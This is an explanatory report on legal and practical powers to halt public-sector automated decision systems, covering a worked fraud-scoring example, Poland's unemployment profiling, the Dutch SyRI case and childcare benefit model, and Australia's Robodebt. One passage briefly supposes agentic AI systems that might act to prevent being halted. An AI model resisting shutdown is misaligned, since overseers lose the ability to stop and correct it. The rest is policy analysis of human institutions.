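# Who can halt a government's own use of an AI system

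## What it means to halt a public AI system, and who might do it

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes official decisions about people. Governments use such systems to check benefit claims for fraud, calculate payments, sort job seekers by the help they will get, and match faces on camera against lists of suspects. Some systems apply rules that officials wrote in advance, such as sending a letter when a claimant's declared income differs from the tax record. Others rely on machine learning, which Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, sums up as data-driven prediction. Developers give the software many past cases, and it finds patterns in them that nobody wrote down. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions,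 counts both kinds as automated decision-making. The difference matters little to the question of who may switch a system off.

Older, rule-based AI systems are still common in government. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 200 government uses of AI, describes long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and only limited use of generative AI, which produces text or images. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 of the 2025 uses had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

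A stop power is the legal or practical ability to make a public body stop using an AI system, temporarily or permanently.

### A risk score, worked through

Many of the disputed systems are risk-scoring models, which rank people or claims by their estimated likelihood of fraud or error so that staff know whom to check. In an invented example, a welfare office receives 10,000 claims in a month, 200 of which contain fraud or a serious error. The model scores each claim from 0 to 100 and flags the 500 claims (5 per cent) that score above 80, a threshold set by managers. Investigators open those 500 files and find a real problem in 150. The other 350 flags, or 70 per cent, were wrong.

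The model does well by the office's own measure. If staff had picked 500 files at random, they could have expected to find about ten problems; using the scores, they found fifteen times as many. Yet seven in ten of the claimants above the threshold had done nothing wrong, mostly because only 2 per cent of claims are bad, so even a good filter flags many honest people. Lowering the threshold to 70 might catch 20 more bad claims but produce 480 more false alarms, and somebody in the office has to decide whether catching those claims justifies the false alarms.

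The harm from a false alarm depends on what the office does next. If an investigator only reads the file, the claimant may never know. If the office suspends payment as soon as the flag appears, 350 households go without money until someone reaches their case. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, classifies them partly by whether the state bears the cost of an error or the recipient does, through suspended benefits, repayment demands or penalties. Two officials can therefore look at the same month's figures and reasonably disagree about whether to halt the model.

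### When the operator is the state

A bank customer who dislikes the bank's credit scoring can try another bank, but a benefit claimant has only one welfare office. The government that runs an AI system also drafts the law that governs it, and usually has a large say in the budgets of the bodies meant to check it. A fine hurts a company, but fining a public body may only move money from one public account to another. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on how to test AI in public services, adds that a single public body may be both the provider and the user of a system, and recommends a written record of who can scrutinise the system and what triggers action.

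From 2014, Poland's job centres used a tool that applied scoring rules to 24 data points about each unemployed person and assigned everyone to one of three groups. About 30 per cent landed in the group with the most serious difficulties, for whom local offices had little to offer. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government itself had decided which data the tool would use, and that the law introducing it gave the unemployed no right to learn how their score was calculated or to demand that a person decide instead.

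But a government is also open to inquiry in ways that few companies are. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules by using freedom of information law and, in one dispute, going to court. The state audit office reviewed the tool, judged it ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. Poland's human rights commissioner then challenged the law behind it before the Constitutional Tribunal.

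### Who can bind the agency and who can only persuade it

Those Polish bodies had very different powers. The table gives the usual position of each possible holder of a stop power; national law varies.

| Holder | Usual means | Can it bind the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Orders staff to stop using the system | Yes, until the head or a successor reverses the order |
| Minister | Directs the department | Usually, unless statute makes the agency independent |
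| Legislature | Repeals the legal basis or withholds money | Yes |
| Courts | Rule the use unlawful or grant an injunction | Yes, once someone entitled to sue does so |
| Data protection authority (regulator of personal data) | Under EU law, can ban a use of data | Yes, subject to appeal |
| Ombudsman (independent investigator of public bodies) | Reports and recommends remedies | Usually no; persuades |
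| Auditors | Publish findings and recommendations | No; persuade |
| City council | Refuses approval or passes a ban | Yes, for the city's own departments, where local law provides for it |
| Budget and purchasing offices | Set conditions for buying, renewing or switching on a system (a procurement gate) | Yes, where money or permission depends on them |
| Supplier | Withdraws the service or declines to renew | Not in law, but it may end the use in practice |

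A "yes" in the last column covers a wide range of powers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, grades public powers from petition to direct order. US workplace inspectors have no power to shut a plant themselves, even when workers face immediate danger, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. The US environmental regulator can issue its own order, for up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. European law on major industrial hazards goes further and requires governments to prohibit the operation of a plant with seriously deficient safety measures. An authority that must first persuade a judge has a weaker and slower power than one that can issue the order itself, even if both are "binding" on paper.

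Advisory bodies often matter indirectly, by bringing evidence or a lawsuit to someone with more power. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about federal AI requirements but could not compel any of them to comply. The Polish commissioner could not give the labour ministry orders but could take a case to judges who had that power.

The supplier differs from the others because its power comes from controlling the product. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore general access until 1 July. A public body that had built a service on either model would have lost that service, even though no regulator had examined it.

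### The forms a stop takes

In a pause, the operator or an authority halts the system but expects that the halt may be lifted. Aviation has the most developed version. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of a second crash and before any finding of cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, only after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly. Perez argues that AI governance has no counterpart to that sequence of halt, repair, proof and conditional return. Without one, a paused system may return to use because the controversy has faded.

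A withdrawal is a public body's decision to stop using a system when no binding order requires it to. The body can act quickly and reverse the decision just as quickly. A prohibition order is a binding decision by a regulator or court that forbids a use. The agency can then go ahead with that use only if it wins an appeal or if the law or the facts change.

An injunction is a court order requiring a particular party to do something or stop doing it, sometimes before the main case is decided. It may cover only what its wording specifies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US court blocked the Interior Department's six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court found no contempt because the injunction covered only the first one. That case concerned a drilling moratorium rather than software,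 but an agency could try the same thing with a scoring tool by retiring the version named in the judgment and launching a similar one under another name.

A system can also lose its legal basis, as happened in Poland. On 6 June 2018, five judges of the Constitutional Tribunal held unanimously that the provision behind the profiling tool was unconstitutional (*The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). The provision failed on a formal ground, because parliament had left the government to decide the scope of the data instead of fixing it in statute. The judges allowed the provision to remain in force for twelve months after the judgment's publication. The government then proposed to abolish the scoring by December 2019. It could instead have asked parliament to write the list of data into the statute, and a ruling on such narrow grounds would probably not have prevented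 that.

Finally, a system may go out of service because the agency or the supplier does not renew the contract, without anyone having ruled on whether the system was lawful or worked well.

Halting a system in any of these ways differs from correcting one person's decision. If a claimant in the invented welfare office successfully appeals against a suspension, the office restores the payment, but the model goes on scoring the other 9,999 claims as before. An agency that gives way to every claimant who complains can keep its system for years, because most people do not complain. The Polish judgment is an unusually clear example of the difference. The Tribunal held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against the assignment to a group, so individuals gained no new remedy, but the same ruling removed the legal basis for the whole system.

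### Four questions for every case

Perez divides any power to stop an AI system into four questions. What can technically be interrupted, where, and with what side effects? Who may interrupt it, and against whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify interrupting it? Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence? He devised the questions for agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision and might even act to prevent a halt. They also work well for a benefit-scoring model, which does none of this. His coding of some 1,400 AI incidents suggests that with economic and social harms, the missing element is mostly legal authority.

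A scoring model is technically easier to halt than most machines, because staff can stop reading risk scores tomorrow and choose files by hand. Software that calculates and pays benefits is more like the chemical plants in Perez's study, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. If an agency switches that software off with nothing in its place, nobody gets paid. Halting a system also doesn't cancel the letters and debts it has already produced.

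In the Polish case, it took four years to become clear that the Tribunal had the authority to halt the system. Evidence is often the scarcest requirement for a halt. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a working public employment system, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare, so a critic may have to argue for a halt without the data needed to settle the matter. In Poland, the auditors had found that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the weakest group, but the challenge succeeded on the form of the legislation.

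Many of the job centres, which worked most closely with the profiling tool, were critical of it early on. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, but they had no means of halting it.

### Why an override is not a stop

The one power job centre staff did have was to reject the computer's result for the person in front of them. Legislators around the world have relied on this safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents that prescribe it. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

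Green's first objection is empirical. People are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. They defer to faulty advice and discard sound advice, and explanations of the output can make them trust it more even when it is mistaken. US judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. His second objection is political. Having a human check the output reassures the public that a poor system is safe to use, and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who used it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed the investigation and not the technology, although he had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Green argues that if officials distrust an algorithm so much that they want staff to override it constantly, they should improve it or stop using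 it.

Poland fits his account. In early figures, clerks changed the result in just under one case in 100. They lacked time and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. At the same override rate, staff in the invented welfare office would set aside about five of the 500 flags. Even if all five were wrong, 345 wrong flags would remain.

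Later research is more favourable to human judgement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which some child protection workers saw an algorithm's assessment and others did not. Injury admissions among children fell by 21 per cent with the tool, and the workers did not follow its predictions mechanically. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and another in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms therefore looks too strong as a general rule. Training, workload and managers' attitudes seem to matter a good deal.

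His conclusion about power still holds despite this evidence, because it does not depend on how well people use their discretion. Someone who can only correct outputs one at a time does not hold a stop power. Overriding a score settles one case, but the same model scores the next claim against the same threshold. A caseworker who notices a pattern of bad flags can only report it to the managers who chose the system.

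Green would move the decision up to the institution. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win approval from the public or an elected body before using it. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's consent for surveillance technology since 2018. A council with this power can refuse a system before it starts, but it can end one already running only if its consent expires or can be withdrawn.

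## The Netherlands: a court ends SyRI, and no one stops the childcare benefit model in time

In the 2010s the Dutch state ran two systems that selected recipients of public money for fraud checks. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment ran SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "System Risk Indication"), which linked the files of several public bodies and looked for contradictions. The tax authority's benefits office ran a risk-scoring model for childcare benefit, which goes to about 583,000 households. Campaigners sued over SyRI, and in February 2020 a court removed its legal basis. By then officials had launched only five projects under the SyRI law. The childcare model scored applications every month and used nationality as an indicator, which disappeared only when it stopped predicting errors.

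### How SyRI produced a risk report

Dutch agencies were linking files to catch benefit fraud years before a law authorised SyRI. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they compared water consumption figures with the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised the project, as The Hague District Court (2020) notes in its SyRI judgment. Investigators responded by moving the linking into a closed environment called the "black box", which they used until 2010. Parliament gave the practice a statutory basis from 1 January 2014. Section 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs the bodies that administer work and income support, allowed the minister to run SyRI, and chapter 5a of the accompanying decree set out the procedure.

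A SyRI project started when at least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, agreed to cooperate and asked the minister to apply the system. They had to state which data they would supply and which risk model they wanted. A steering group of agencies advised the minister, who announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette.

The decree listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and civic integration duties. The list was closed, but the court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that would fall outside it.

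The analysis had two phases. In the first, a foundation that handles data for municipalities replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and compared the coded files with the risk model. The model gave points for each indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and a total above the cut-off counted as a potential hit. One of the state's examples was a person who drew welfare as a single householder and healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to an analysis unit in the ministry's inspectorate. In the second phase, that unit examined each case and decided which deserved investigation, and the minister issued a risk report on those to the participating bodies.

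A risk report could stay in a register for up to two years. People could ask whether it held a report about them, but the law did not require anyone to notify them.

### What SyRI found

The five projects covered parts of Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem and two areas of Rotterdam. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". Gemeente Rotterdam's *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (2018), a municipal notice, announced that from 25 June 2018 officials would combine the data of all households in Bloemhof and Hillesluis.

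The results were poor. Buitenweg and Van Ark (2018), a written exchange between an opposition MP and Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, lists 137 risk reports on individuals in Capelle, which led to 41 addresses. A second exchange, Buitenweg and Van Ark (2019), adds that the reports were not used in any investigation. Agencies had filled in some data fields incorrectly, so the links between files did not work properly. Press reports had described 113 investigated files in Capelle, 62 of them without any violation. Van Ark replied that those files came from ordinary cooperation between agencies and had nothing to do with SyRI.

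Members of parliament learned this slowly. The ministry received the Capelle evaluation in March 2018 but did not publish it until June 2019. When Van Ark answered questions in December 2018, she did not mention the evaluation, and said that officials could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure because they had destroyed the data, as the law required. She later blamed staff changes for the delay, denied that the ministry had hidden disappointing results and conceded that it should have published sooner. In the Eindhoven and Capelle projects, the foundation had kept source files for almost eighteen months beyond the four-week limit.

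### The lawsuit

On 27 March 2018 a coalition sued the state. Its members were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy organisations (Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten and Privacy First), an association of psychotherapists' practices, the National Client Council (which represents benefit recipients) and two well-known writers. The trade union federation FNV joined later that year.

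Dutch law lets an organisation sue on behalf of the interests its articles commit it to protect. The court accepted four of the organisations on that basis. It turned away the client council, a consultative body without legal personality, and both writers, because they could not show that SyRI had processed data about them. Hardly anyone could have shown that, given how little the state told people about the use of their data. If Dutch law had admitted only individuals with a proven personal stake, the case would probably have ended at this stage.

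The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims the article lists and is necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, the interference must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion, and must be no harsher than needed. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they must set an act aside if it conflicts with a treaty provision that binds everyone.

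The state had a serious defence. It argued that fraud costs a great deal and weakens public support for social security, and the claimants did not dispute its figures, which included half a billion to one billion euros in welfare fraud. It said SyRI only compared facts that agencies already held, using "a simple decision tree", and did not learn from data or predict who would commit an offence. On that account, SyRI was rule-based automation. A risk report was not proof by itself. An agency still had to investigate, and citizens could appeal against any sanction. The law limited which data could be used, required the data to be coded, set deadlines for destroying files and gave the final selection to a separate unit. The state refused to publish the risk model and its indicators because offenders could then adjust their behaviour.

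The court accepted much of this. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, and that the government should use new technology for it. It rejected the claimants' argument that SyRI's meagre results made it unnecessary, because European case law does not require a state to prove beforehand that an instrument works. It also accepted, as a working assumption, that the state was not using deep learning or data mining, although the wording of the law allowed both.

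SyRI failed the fair balance test, chiefly because nobody outside the government could check it. The legislation did not disclose which facts counted as signs of fraud, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate validated it. People could not meaningfully contest risk reports against them. The court could not verify the state's claim that the model was a "simple decision tree", because the state had chosen not to show it the model. Because SyRI was used only in poor districts, it might also link fraud with low income or a migration background, and the court could not tell without seeing the model whether the safeguards dealt with that risk of bias. The inspectorate's human check did not help, because its method was also secret.

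The court also objected to how projects were approved. Each participating body judged whether its own data were necessary, and nobody independent reviewed the combined files before the minister approved the project. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The state had assessed the privacy risks once, when it made the law, and could not explain why it had not assessed them for each project, when there had been only five.

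The judges placed the burden on the state to show adequate safeguards, and secrecy made that impossible. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or caught the wrong people, because they lacked the evidence to decide that. They objected to a secret model "without further legal safeguards to compensate" but did not demand full publication, which suggests that a strong independent review might have saved SyRI.

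### What the court struck down and what it left standing

On 5 February 2020, just over 22 months after the summons, The Hague District Court ruled that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the decree had no binding effect. Formally, the ruling protects only the four successful organisations and the people whose interests they represent. Privacy First represents all citizens of the Netherlands, so this restriction means little in practice.

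The court left in force Section 64 of the same act, which lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud without SyRI. It dismissed every other claim, including demands that the state disclose two risk models and destroy all the data it had collected. It did not assess the request for a ban on processing, which it read as concerning only the two writers. The judges took away SyRI's legal basis but issued no separate order to halt, so Privacy First overstated the judgment when it later described it as a decision that the government had to stop profiling citizens immediately.

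The court did not rule on whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made by machine alone, or on whether the SyRI law was clear enough to be a proper legal basis. It held that using risk profiles in enforcement does not in itself violate Article 8, so parliament remained free to write a better law.

The government did not appeal. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2020) gave its reasons in a letter to parliament of 23 April 2020. It said that SyRI had not proved itself in fighting fraud, that no SyRI projects were running, and that no agency had asked for a new one for some time. The ministry would refuse any new requests. It would continue other risk-based checks and wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards.

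The government therefore lost little from the judgment. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. Privacy First, a claimant in the case, credits the lawsuit for that. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with its claim. The judgment also had effects beyond SyRI. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems after the ruling, and many municipal councils questioned similar local systems.

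### The childcare benefit model

The tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks much of it later, which leaves the scheme open to abuse. From 2011, political pressure pushed the benefits office towards fighting fraud. The pressure grew after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which criminals registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The fullest account of the office's methods is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020.

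From 2013 the office used what it called a risk classification model. Unlike SyRI as the state described it, this model used machine learning. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications to estimate how closely a new application resembled the incorrect ones. It weighed several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre, and produced a score between 0 and 1. Each month employees checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see why the model had selected them. The office also told the National Ombudsman that it checked, in principle, everything above 0.8. It could hold back payment while it waited for documents, so a high score could cost a family money before anyone had established an error.

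One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the scoring sheet for May 2018, the nationality field added 8 points or subtracted 1. The director of the benefits office confirmed that being non-Dutch raised the estimated risk, though never enough for a high score on its own. Dutch people with a second nationality counted as Dutch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said it began in 2013.

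The regulator concluded that the office had discriminated by treating comparable applicants differently without an objective justification, and that it could have used less intrusive information. Nationality was plausibly relevant, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, and nationality partly determines the grounds on which they may do so. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and it treated everyone without Dutch nationality as a greater risk, whatever their residence status.

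The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and sometimes demanded thousands of euros back. A separate team looked for organised fraud, often by investigating childcare providers and then the parents who used them. The team also searched by nationality. An order form from July 2013 was for monthly data on the nationality of everyone involved in a benefit claim, and in two investigations staff retrieved data on all applicants of a particular nationality.

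One such investigation, CAF 11, led the office to stop payments to more than 200 families in 2014. Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP, later told parliament that the grounds had been false. He said that parents had sent in documents without learning which ones the office wanted, and that decisions on objections took eighteen months to two years when they should have taken six weeks. The scoring model had not selected these families, so switching it off would not have helped them.

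The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). From 4 November 2013 to 27 February 2020, staff used it to record and share suspicions of fraud, established fraud and requests for information from other agencies. It covered at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. FSV was a database and made no predictions, but officials consulted it when building risk models and when deciding whether to impose a penalty on someone who owed money. An unproven suspicion recorded in one procedure could therefore affect how a person was treated in another.

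### Who warned, and what power they had

The first warnings reached people outside the tax authority in 2017, while the nationality indicator was still in use.

| Date | Who | What they did | Power over the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and July 2017 | Informants | Told the data protection authority about the office's use of nationality | None |
| July 2017 | Data protection authority | Questioned the tax authority, which denied the allegation | Binding; under the GDPR, from May 2018, it could ban a use of data |
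| 9 August 2017 | National Ombudsman | Reported on the harsh treatment of 232 families | Recommendations only |
| From September 2017 | MPs, notably Omtzigt | Obtained written answers and raised the cases in debate | A single MP can only ask; a majority can change the law or force out a minister |
| 2019 | Journalists, above all at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws | Made the affair national news | Publicity |
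| April 2019 | Data protection authority | Inspected the benefits office and took its scoring sheets | As above |

The Ombudsman had good evidence early. Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017) investigated for his office how the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, had cut off the 232 families. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play") called the authority's approach disproportionately harsh and gave it three months to respond to the recommendations. The Belastingdienst (2017) replied on 7 November in *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"*, and three days later Snel (2017), the responsible state secretary, forwarded the reply to parliament in *Kinderopvang*. The procedure had worked as intended, but the families still had no remedy. The tax publisher Nextens reports that the Ombudsman later had to repeat his recommendation to Snel, after the Council of State,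 the highest administrative court, ruled in one family's case. The judges found that this family could not pay for the last months of childcare in 2014 because the tax authority had suddenly stopped the benefit.

That ruling concerned one household's repayment for one year. The other families still depended on the state secretary being willing to apply the same reasoning to their cases.

The data protection authority had the strongest power and suspected the right thing, but it lacked proof. In July 2017 it asked the tax authority about nationality. The tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were wrong. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that the answer had been incorrect or incomplete, and inspectors visited the office, interviewed staff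 and obtained the scoring sheets. The model had stopped using the nationality indicator six months earlier.

In the SyRI case, the state refused to show its model, and the judges held the refusal against it. In the childcare benefits case, the regulator had to establish the facts itself, so the tax authority's false denial delayed it by almost two years. The regulator had two tips and a written denial to test, which seems enough to justify an inspection. An earlier inspection might have found the indicator while it was still in use.

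### When the childcare systems stopped

The nationality indicator had disappeared from the scoring sheet by October 2018, but no regulator or court removed it. During a routine retraining, the model's developers had found that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications. The tax authority explained that better public information and an improved application form had reduced errors. If the indicator had still predicted errors, it would presumably have stayed.

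The model remained in use without it. The inspectors obtained a scoring sheet from April 2019, twenty months after the Ombudsman's report, and the regulator still described the model in the present tense in July 2020.

The tax authority withdrew FSV, its fraud detection system, on 27 February 2020, three weeks after the SyRI judgment. It did so under pressure, and Digital Freedom Fund attributes the closure to the regulator's investigations. The authority also kept old records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities until 30 June 2020, although the population register had stopped supplying this information in 2014.

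In July 2020 the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the benefits office had broken data protection law by keeping those second nationalities, by using nationality in the model and by using it to look for organised fraud. After a parliamentary inquiry, the government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The regulator then fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the three violations. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) wrote to parliament about the case on 7 December 2021, more than three years after the indicator had been dropped. A further fine of €3.7 million, for FSV, followed in April 2022. Both fines came too late to stop the practices, which had already ended.

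The regulator has continued to find similar systems. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) sent parliament the results of an investigation into RAM, a tax database used for risk analysis, and six comparable systems. The regulator found that the tax authority had processed data in RAM unlawfully and had distinguished between people by nationality, among other things, without any known justification. It also found that the authority had escaped supervision for years by not reporting the processing to its own data protection officer or to the regulator, which meant the regulator could not halt processing it did not know about.

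In August 2025 the regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to check whether its selection tools complied with the law, including the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, according to a briefing for the state secretary, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie* (2025). The tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, when the regulator sent the state secretary its reassessment of the authority's privacy organisation, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026).

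### The law on data-sharing partnerships

Some Dutch authorities have become more open since these cases, through a public algorithm register and Amsterdam's published tests of its own welfare model. Meanwhile, Parliament has given agencies a broader legal basis for combining files. In late April 2020, less than three months after the SyRI judgment, the government introduced the bill for the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS in Dutch), which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". A month after the government decided not to appeal, Platform Burgerrechten wrote to the cabinet on behalf of the SyRI coalition. Its letter, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), pointed out that the court had found SyRI's limits too loose and its protection against abuse and arbitrariness inadequate.

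The act covers more participants than SyRI did and has a different purpose. *What does the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS) mean*, a guide by the consultancy ICTRecht, describes it as regulating data sharing between public and private parties to fight "subversive crime". The term refers to organised crime that corrupts ordinary institutions. The private parties can include banks. The act applies to four existing partnerships: the Financial Expertise Centre; iCOV, which traces criminal and unexplained assets; the regional centres against organised crime; and the Care and Safety Houses, which coordinate help and enforcement for people with complex problems.

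Two parties to the SyRI case, the FNV and the National Client Council, feared that the act would produce new benefits scandals. The data protection authority opposed several drafts, according to the trade magazine Computable. The government amended the bill and continued with it. Computable reported that the justice minister won over doubters in the liberal party D66 in the Senate. She promised that exceptions to the duty to tell people when their data is shared would not become the norm.

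The *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS; Staatsblad, 2024) is dated 19 June 2024. A second act, the *wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024), followed a week later to give parliament a say before the government names further partnerships. The WGS has been in force since 1 March 2025.

The nickname is partly fair. Like SyRI, the WGS lets public bodies pool files they collected for other purposes, and citizens will find it hard to see what happens to the data. But the act specifies which information the partners may share and for what purpose, and unlike the SyRI law, it requires them to notify the people concerned. These provisions answer some of the court's objections, at least if the exceptions to notification stay narrow.

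The SyRI judgment does not apply to the WGS, so opponents would need to bring a new case against that act to stop a partnership in court. The same organisations could bring it under Article 8 without first finding a person whose data a partnership had used. They would have to show that the new safeguards still fail to strike a fair balance, and this time the state could cite a notification duty and a vote in parliament on any further partnerships.

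## Australia's Robodebt: a misled ombudsman, ignored tribunals and a court case

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments from people, many of whom owed nothing. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law. Lawyers at Social Services warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful. Five years later, after tribunal rulings, two ombudsman investigations and two lawsuits, a minister told staff to stop using the method.

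Most of what is known about those years comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) condenses its findings.

### How averaging produced a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to Human Services, but the scheme checked those reports against the annual pay recorded by the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the year's pay by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that figure was higher than the reported one, Human Services invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded part of the benefit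 back.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 in a year, all in 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 she has no work, claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports zero earnings. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her pay in the fortnights she worked, but this doesn't offset the false debt because she claimed no benefit then.

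Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. It applied the same division to everybody, and the result was reliable only for people with steady pay.

Officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Robodebt applied it on a large scale to people who had not replied. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Human Services' own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

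### The warnings inside government

The 2014 legal advice concluded that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Early in 2015, Social Services told Human Services that the plan needed new legislation. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee that March did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change, and ministers approved it.

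Outside criticism intensified in December 2016, and the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on 6 January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, had officials stop work on the advice because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. It also found that she had prevented the consultancy PwC from delivering a critical report that was almost finished. The anti-corruption commission later found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

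In August 2018, Social Services received draft advice on averaging from an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. It paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised, and Human Services kept raising debts for more than a year.

From February to August 2017, Human Services paused part of the scheme by not applying averaged figures to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. The minister, Alan Tudge, also had staff add a manual step before the calculation. But the Royal Commission found that he was not open to ending averaging itself, although by July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. The scheme continued under a new name. An agency head can act much faster than any outside body, as one later did when pausing penalties for job seekers, but here the people with that power were defending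 the system.

### The tribunal rulings

Anyone who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. A tribunal member heard the evidence afresh and made a new decision in place of the official's. That decision was binding, but only in that case. In 2016 and 2017, members set aside some debts that relied on averaging. In the most important ruling, on 8 March 2017, the tribunal held that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence that a debt existed.

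Human Services did not appeal, which the Royal Commission regarded as an admission that the ruling was correct. But the ruling did not lead the department to cancel any other debts. The official in charge of appeals told the commission that she had never read it, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department's chief lawyer knew of the ruling by 18 May 2017.

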